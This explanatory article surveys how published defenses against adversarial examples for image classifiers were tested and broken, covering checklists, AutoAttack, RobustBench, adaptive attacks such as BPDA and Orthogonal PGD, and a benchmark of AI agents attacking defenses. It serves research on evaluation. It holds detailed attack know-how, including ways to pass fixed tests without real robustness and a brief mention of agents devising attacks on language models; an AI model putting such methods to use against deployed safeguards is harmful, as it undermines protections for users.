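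The checklist has three levels: severe flaws that can invalidate a claim, common pitfalls, and special cases. Several of its checks would have exposed problems in the ICLR papers:

| Check | Level | Problem in a 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The attack has access to the whole defense | Severe | Guo's attacker never knew about the transformation |
| Attacks always succeed if the budget is large enough | Severe | Ma's adaptive attack had no distance limit and never fooled the full detector |
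| Examples made against another network do less damage than a white-box attack | Common pitfall | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 67% accuracy on such examples and 80% under white-box attack |
| The attack handles randomness properly | Common pitfall | Xie's attacker prepared for only 21 fixed patterns |

The first item on the list is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues cautioned that the items were "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass them all, while some of the strongest defenses, such as Mądry's, did not satisfy every one.

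### AutoAttack

The guidelines left testers with a lot of tuning to do. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could overestimate robustness, and blamed the lack of a reliable test that needs no adjustment for each defense. They developed AutoAttack as such a test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, using each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed on.

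The first attack is PGD with an automatic step size. The initial step is twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

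The second attack uses the same algorithm with a different loss. The usual loss depends on the probability of the true label, which can get so close to 1 that the gradient disappears. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct. Its probability is then about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the other two probabilities become so small that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds them to zero. The usual loss is then flat. Defensive distillation had looked robust for much the same reason. Croce and Hein's loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

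loss = −( z_true − z_best wrong ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

Here z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets nine wrong labels, one at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, accuracy was 79.67% under the first attack and 41.16% under the second.

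The third attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes, measures how they affect the network's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random networks, mostly from papers at recent leading conferences. For all but one network, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining network, the difference was only 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that took far more computation.

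No single attack would have been enough. On at least one network, the first attack left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The worst gap was 59 points for the third attack and 70 for the fourth, but no more than 12 for the second. Croce and Hein recommended the combination as a minimum test for any new defense, and didn't claim it was the strongest attack possible.

### RobustBench, and what a fixed test misses

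The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of network, which correspond closely to the study's three types of obfuscated gradients:

| Excluded from RobustBench | Type of obfuscated gradient | Why a standard test is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with zero gradients | Shattered | BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defense |
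| Networks that use randomness | Stochastic | Averaging may not be enough, and answers vary between runs |
| Networks that run an optimization loop | Vanishing or exploding | Backpropagation is very difficult or expensive |

Six of the seven defenses broken in 2018 would be ineligible under these rules, and the seventh, Ma's detector, doesn't fit the format because it flags images instead of labelling them. The rules also exclude defenses that may have some real robustness, such as the diffusion purifiers, which use randomness and a long loop. Croce and colleagues accepted this bias and said they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for such defenses.

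AutoAttack also automatically checks for one of the study's warning signs, a black-box attack beating white-box ones. It displays a warning if its black-box attack, a random search, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The idea came from a network whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with more than 10 points of the drop due to the random search. Restarting that search 30 times lowered accuracy to 7.40%, so the standard test had found most of the problem but still overestimated accuracy by more than a factor of two.

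A defender can also pass AutoAttack without making a network more robust. Three of its attacks need gradients, and a rounding step in front of the network removes those gradients. The random search doesn't need gradients, but it works poorly when the scores are noisy, so the defender can add randomness. An attacker who knew about both steps could use BPDA and average over the noise. As with Carlini's cipher, when the attack is fixed in advance, a defender can find a change that stops it and does little else. A defender may even do this by accident, as several of the ICLR groups probably did.

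*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the 2020 paper that broke thirteen newer defenses, argues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is most useful for ordinary networks with adversarial training, which have no extra step for an attacker to work around. RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks designed for a particular entry, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

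### How much did testing change?

The clearest figures come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which puts the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Code was available for all thirteen defenses the paper examined, either publicly or on request.

These figures are rough. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay about the same thirteen papers, Carlini (2020) counts three without an adaptive attack, so "nearly all" means ten of thirteen, or 77%. The figure for 2018 depends on how serious an attack has to be to count, because six of the seven broken ICLR papers had reported some attack by someone who knew about the defense. Providing code on request is also easier than publishing it, and when Croce and Hein asked for models in 2020, several groups didn't reply or couldn't supply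 them.

The thirteen defenses weren't a random sample either, since the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas. And Carlini, who helped with all three counts, had been campaigning for adaptive attacks throughout this period. Still, the rise is too large for these problems alone to explain, and the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, because their main point in the 2020 paper was that the new attacks were still too weak.

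The 2018 study was only partly responsible for the change. Researchers submitted the ICLR papers in October 2017, before the study existed, so it can't have caused the rise from almost none to one third. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors earlier in 2017, and Mądry's group had argued for stronger attacks. Uesato's group at DeepMind also published a warning about weak attacks in 2018.

The study's influence on the later tools is easier to trace. The study led to the ICML talk, which led to Carlini's advice and then to the 2019 guidelines. RobustBench cites it for BPDA and for averaging gradients over random draws. One could reasonably credit the study with giving testers a shared vocabulary and two practical methods. But the rise in adaptive attacks after 2018 could have come as much from the guidelines, or from researchers' fear that their own defenses would be broken next.

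### When the warning signs became a pass mark

Researchers also adopted the study's list of five warning signs but, despite its authors' caution, often treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. For example, if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, something is probably wrong with the longer attack, but the longer attack may be weak even when this sign is absent.

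*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) is an example of the newer practice. It has a section of "sanity checks" based on the study's list, including whether black-box attacks do less damage than white-box ones and whether accuracy falls to zero at large budgets, and it presents the results as showing that the defense doesn't rely on gradient masking. The defense may well be sound, but these checks can't establish that. The 2018 study had made a similar argument. It gave two reasons for believing that Mądry's defense didn't obfuscate gradients, and one was that his group had run every test on the list.

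Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cited eight papers that had used the signs as a checklist, and tested one of the defenses involved. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside a network, usually to its weights:

noisy weight = weight + α · noise

The noise has the same spread as the weights in that layer, and the network learns the multiplier α during adversarial training. The defense's developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

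Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked these networks with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first using one random draw per gradient and then averaging over 25. They also added noise to a transformer, a different type of network, and tested it on all 1,000 classes with five draws per gradient. The table shows the versions with one noise multiplier per layer.

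| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Transformer, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| Transformer, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to help by about 2.5 to 10 points. With averaging, every noisy network is less robust than the same network without noise. The group found the same reversal in all 16 versions it tested, which varied in the budget, where the noise went and how many multipliers the network learned.

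The checklist probably misses this because its tests mostly compare one attack with another. Masking has to be fairly severe before it changes how the attacks rank. At the smaller budget, the noise made PGD on the ResNet about 7.6 points less effective. That is enough to make a small loss of robustness look like a gain, but PGD still beat the one-step attack, which left 77.60% accuracy.

The noise may also have weakened the adversarial examples used in training. That would explain why the noisy networks were less robust but more accurate on normal images (82.02% against 78.12% for the ResNet at the larger budget).

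Popovic and colleagues recommended adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warned that even this wouldn't catch every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to checklists more generally, because most of their tests give a yes or no and reveal little about what has happened to the loss surface. It proposes measuring how much a defense masks gradients. This could have helped here, since the noise only partly hid the gradients.

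### Did reviewers get stricter?

The direct evidence on reviewing comes from a few published reviews rather than from conference rules. One is a review of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which proposed a detector and appeared at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2019. The reviewer liked the paper but wanted more testing and questioned its use of BPDA, pointing out that the attack's objective was differentiable and could be backpropagated through directly. Hardly anyone could have made that objection before 2018. NeurIPS accepted the paper anyway, and the defense was among the thirteen broken the following year.

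The NeurIPS reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* show how quickly the study's methods had become familiar. One reviewer cited the 2018 study and the 2019 guidelines, and complained that the attacks on the thirteen defenses weren't new because they mostly used BPDA, averaged gradients or better-tuned versions of PGD. The same reviewer asked how many of the defenses AutoAttack alone could have broken. Another reviewer, a self-described security expert, said the paper revealed the low quality of the defense papers conferences accept.

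RobustBench's developers thank the NeurIPS 2021 reviewers for suggestions that made the paper's discussion of standard and adaptive attacks more balanced.

These reviewers knew what makes a good test, but two of the three examples are reviews of papers about testing, which conferences are likely to send to specialists. Showing that reviewing in general had become stricter would require comparing ordinary reviews of defense papers from before and after 2018.

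Carlini's essay suggests that many defense papers never reached such an expert. He estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 defense papers, too many for the available specialists. Some weak papers would therefore be accepted by luck. Suppose a conference receives 75 flawed defenses and sends each to three reviewers, who each have an even chance of noticing the flaw. All three will miss it one time in eight, so about nine papers will get through review with the flaw unnoticed.

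Carlini expected to find that defenses had undeniably improved since 2018, but he ended up unsure. Researchers now tried to break their own defenses, but he thought they had little reason to try hard. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which is difficult to publish. Good attacks also take time, and reviewers rarely insisted on them, though he didn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

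He also blamed reviewers for rewarding overly broad claims. In his experience, they rejected good papers that claimed robustness only under a restricted threat model, and wanted impressive accuracy against every kind of attacker. This works against the study's first two recommendations, because a narrow claim tested properly may be less likely to be published than a much broader one tested badly.

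## Did later defenses still fail in the same way?

Researchers kept breaking published defenses until at least 2024, but obfuscated gradients explained only some of the failures. Other defenses looked robust because their developers had tested them with attacks that were aimed at the wrong target, were stopped too early, or didn't account for the defense.

### Two defenses from CVPR 2018

Two papers at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, proposed defenses described as white-box. Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, cut the accuracy of both to 0% on ImageNet. They allowed changes of only 4/255, a tighter limit than either defense paper had considered.

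Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The replacement step has no usable gradient, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA. Their attack succeeded 97% of the time at forcing a chosen wrong label, where success meant that the label came up nine times out of ten.

The other defense, the High-level representation Guided Denoiser, cleans each image with a trained neural network. It has no randomness, and its gradients are exact and easy to compute. Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and every targeted attack succeeded. The denoiser's developers had tested it only against an attacker who didn't know it was there, and they said so in their paper. As with Guo's image transformations, the new attack therefore refutes a broader claim of white-box robustness but not the original measurements,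 which Athalye and Carlini thought were of little use.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-examined thirteen newer defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented all of them. They chose papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea. For each one, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have been too weak, and built the simplest attack that would check the guess.

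The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results, and the developers of the other one didn't reply. These confirmations make an error like the one in the attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) much less likely.

Carlini counted three papers without an adaptive attack, but the joint paper's own descriptions suggest there may have been four. One of the four is borderline because it presents EMPIR, a set of low-precision networks whose developers had used a stand-in gradient much like BPDA's.

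In the table, figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 0.031 unless it says otherwise.

| Defense | Original result | New result | Main problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Masked gradients |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | Under 5% | Masked gradients |
| A new training loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | Masked gradients |
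| ME-Net, which drops and rebuilds pixels | 35% | 15% | No averaging over random draws |
| Mixup inference, which blends in other images | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks, not gradients |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | Too few steps, and too small |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% | Weak attack, cause unclear |
| Image compression, on MNIST | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Broken by a median of 14.8 pixels | Attack ignored the defense |
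| Generative classifier | – | 1% | Attacked every part at once |
| Detector based on noise | 71.4% detected | 0% detected | Wrong objective |
| Detector with two opposing tests | – | Under 1% | Four objectives in one loss |
| Detector for speech recognition | Attack often failed | Attack always succeeded | Faulty loss or code |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% | 11% | Wrong objective |

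Some defenses kept their accuracy above zero under attack. Mixup inference kept 43.9% because its underlying network was adversarially trained and had 42.5% accuracy by itself. ME-Net's result is more surprising because its network received only ordinary training on damaged and rebuilt images. Yet the researchers couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, even after removing the rebuilding step. They thought this training might produce a little real robustness.

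### k-Winners-Take-All, step by step

k-Winners-Take-All masks its gradients on purpose. ICLR accepted it for 2020, two years after Athalye's group had argued that masking was a fundamental flaw.

An ordinary unit in a neural network passes on its value if that value is positive. This defense passes on only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer has the values 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image lowers the second value to 0.49, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.50 and 0. This can also change which values later layers keep, so the final scores jump. The version the researchers attacked kept the largest tenth of the values in each layer.

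The defense's developers had run PGD for up to 40 steps. When Tramèr and his co-authors ran it for 400, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the network's scores along a random direction and saw jumps even for changes of less than 0.1%. Between jumps, the loss is roughly constant, so the gradient contains no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

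They therefore needed the slope of the loss over a wider area. Much as Uesato's group had done with PixelDefend, they compared the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the image. The random changes had a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value, so each comparison spans many plateaus and the estimate includes the jumps. (The formula in the long version of the 2020 paper averages the network's own gradients instead, which would leave the jumps out. This is probably a slip, because the conference version describes the method as finite differences, meaning comparisons of this kind.)

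The attack used 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. It lowered accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one with adversarial training. The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the defense removed nearly all of that robustness. Thermometer encoding had also reduced the robustness gained from adversarial training, and in both cases the attack used in training was too weak.

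The developers had checked for masking by testing the defense on adversarial examples made against a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest black-box attack. But two models with the same design can work quite differently inside. By the 2020 paper's estimate, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

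### How many of the thirteen masked their gradients?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* doesn't say how many defenses failed because of gradient masking, and the number depends on what counts as masking. The paper explicitly identifies it in two defenses, k-Winners-Take-All and the error-correcting codes. In the second, a programming accident caused the masking. The code applied a logarithm straight after an exponential, and although the two cancel mathematically, computing them in sequence makes the gradients numerically unstable. A third defense, the new training loss, failed for a reason the paper calls similar.

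ME-Net and Mixup inference bring the number to five. Their developers hadn't handled randomness properly, which the 2018 study counted as a kind of obfuscated gradient. The other eight defenses failed mainly for other reasons, though three of them are debatable because EMPIR, the generative classifier and the detector with two opposing tests all had random or non-differentiable parts that could have made attacks harder.

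The networks trained to disagree are a clear example of a defense that failed without gradient masking. Their developers had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the attack could barely reach the edge of the permitted range. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. That attack didn't exist when the defense came out, but the developers could have found most of the drop in accuracy by changing two settings.

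The last defense in the table failed in a subtler way. An ordinary classifier picks a label, then a detector for that label accepts or rejects the image, so an attacker only has to fool the classifier and one detector. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong labels. It could therefore raise the truck detector's score when the classifier's answer was "ship", even though only the ship detector mattered. Tramèr and his co-authors chose one wrong label at a time and attacked both the classifier and that label's detector. They had initially expected this defense to hold, and they found its design simple and its original evaluation mostly sound.

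Carlini's essay on the same thirteen papers was harsher. He wrote that the defenses were failing in basically the same way as before, and that in every case the results came from making optimization harder. The joint paper doesn't support this, since it finds no reason to suspect masking in either of the last two examples and describes badly chosen loss functions as a separate and deeper problem. With such a loss, even a perfect optimizer could fail to produce an adversarial example.

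For this reason, a fixed set of strong attacks can also fall short. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defenses. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while attacks designed for those defenses broke them completely.

### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Detectors make it especially easy to choose a bad loss, because the attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues developed a general solution, Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent. Each step targets only the classifier if it doesn't yet give the chosen wrong label, and only the detector otherwise, so the attack doesn't use more of its budget on a goal it has already met.

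Taking turns isn't always enough, because a step that helps against the classifier may undo the progress against the detector. The attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If a is the best direction for the current goal and b the best direction for the other one, it moves along

a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) · b

Suppose an image has two pixels, with a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0). Following a would raise the first pixel, which would change the detector's score. The formula gives (0, 4), so the attack changes only the second pixel. This still helps against the classifier and, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

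Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors that nobody had broken, all from leading conferences in security, computer vision or AI. They reduced the accuracy of all four protected classifiers to 0%, and each detector did worse than random guessing at telling adversarial images from normal ones.

One of the four, the Honeypot defense, trains a network to have deliberate weak spots. Ordinary attacks exploit these first, and a detector recognizes the patterns they produce. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks at a budget of 0.01. At the same budget, the new attack succeeded every time when the detector was set to flag 5% of normal images. When the detector was set to flag half of normal images, the version of the attack that took turns succeeded 50.5% of the time, and the version that removed the conflicting part of each step succeeded 93% of the time. Honeypot's developers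 confirmed that the attack images evaded their detector.

These detectors had seemed robust largely because earlier attacks combined the two goals badly. That is a different problem from a missing gradient, although a detector's gradients can also be misleading.

### A defense from 2024 that failed three times

A defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, again had masked gradients. Carlini (2024) doesn't name the defense in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. It is probably Sabre, a defense from that conference that filters and reconstructs images, because a later benchmark co-written by Carlini includes three versions of Sabre.

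Carlini broke the defense by changing one line of the developers' own attack code. They had used BPDA on a step that didn't need it, which replaced a usable gradient with a poor approximation. When he removed BPDA, accuracy fell to 0%. The developers replied that their code release had been incomplete, and added a component with a rounding step. Rounding needs BPDA, but this time they had left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time. They released a third version with much larger changes in May 2024, and he broke it by disabling one line.

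The developers knew about the main remedy from the 2018 study, but applied it in the wrong place and then left it out where it was needed. The first mistake was in the attack, not the defense, and it shows that a small error in an attack can make a differentiable defense look robust.

A simpler warning sign was the paper's own claim of over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same gray square. A classifier has to give all those squares the same label, so with ten digits it will be right about 10% of the time. The paper on error-correcting codes, one of the thirteen from 2020, had similarly claimed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a ten-class problem. It had even presented its results as evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking.

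The 2024 paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The developers explained that their defense improved accuracy by removing noise from the images. Carlini pointed out that an attacker who did nothing would then cause more errors than the attacks in the paper.

### Can AI agents break defenses unaided?

Breaking a defense takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published image defenses and asked them to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images for each one. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. An agent counted as breaking a defense if the defense's accuracy on the altered images fell below half of its normal level.

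The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. Agents worked through four stages: running the defense, making it differentiable, trying a one-step attack, and extending that to PGD. This is how far the best agent on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got:

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defense in a usable form | 31 |
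| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack | 13 |
| PGD | 11 |

The agent broke 11 of the 51 defenses, or about 21%. Together, the tested agents broke 14. Old software was a major obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Obfuscated gradients were another obstacle. When an agent had gradients that didn't lead towards adversarial examples, it never found the right fix.

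Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only about 13% of the real defenses. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37%. Agents have since improved, and in *Claudini* (2026) they devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2025 scores therefore probably understate how many image defenses current agents could break.

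Even a perfect attacker wouldn't score 100% on this benchmark, because it includes Mądry's method and several variants of it. The best known attack leaves Mądry's CIFAR-10 network with just over half of its normal accuracy, so the network would narrowly count as unbroken. A defense the agent fails to break may be robust, or it may run on software the agent couldn't handle. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively break a defense, because they may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

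### What about the typical defense?

Researchers choose which defenses to attack, and failed attacks are hard to publish, so a long list of broken defenses could give a misleading picture of the rest. This problem affects the two studies from 2018 least, because Athalye and his co-authors set out to cover every paper of a certain kind at one conference. Across the two studies, the researchers broke nine of eleven defenses at least partly.

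The thirteen defenses from 2020 are a weaker guide because, as Carlini wrote, he and his colleagues picked ones that "looked interesting". They reported every defense they picked, so they didn't drop any that proved hard to break, and they chose some because they expected them to be strong. But they wanted a different idea each time, which probably led them to pass over many small variations on adversarial training. Bryniarski's group tested only detectors, and Carlini picked the 2024 defense after seeing impossible numbers in the paper.

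In Croce and Hein's tests with AutoAttack, by contrast, only 13 of the 49 networks lost more than 10 points. A typical network in that group had an inflated score but was still somewhat robust. Many of these networks used adversarial training. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defense, so some of the true losses may be larger.

Much of the evidence also comes from one researcher, Carlini. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, as evidence of a persistent cycle of new defenses and new breaks, and Carlini is an author of all three. He also helped attack the two CVPR defenses and the four detectors, and broke the 2024 defense himself. The choice of targets therefore partly reflects his interests, but this doesn't make the results wrong. Most of the developers confirmed them in 2020, and other groups have broken defenses too.

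Most defenses have probably never faced a serious outside attack. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples, though some were false matches. Only 211 were clearly defenses, had public code and differed enough from one another to include. The researchers spent a few hours on each and could run the code from only 46. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The researchers reported that later work had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. For most of the other defenses, nobody knows how much of the claimed robustness is real.
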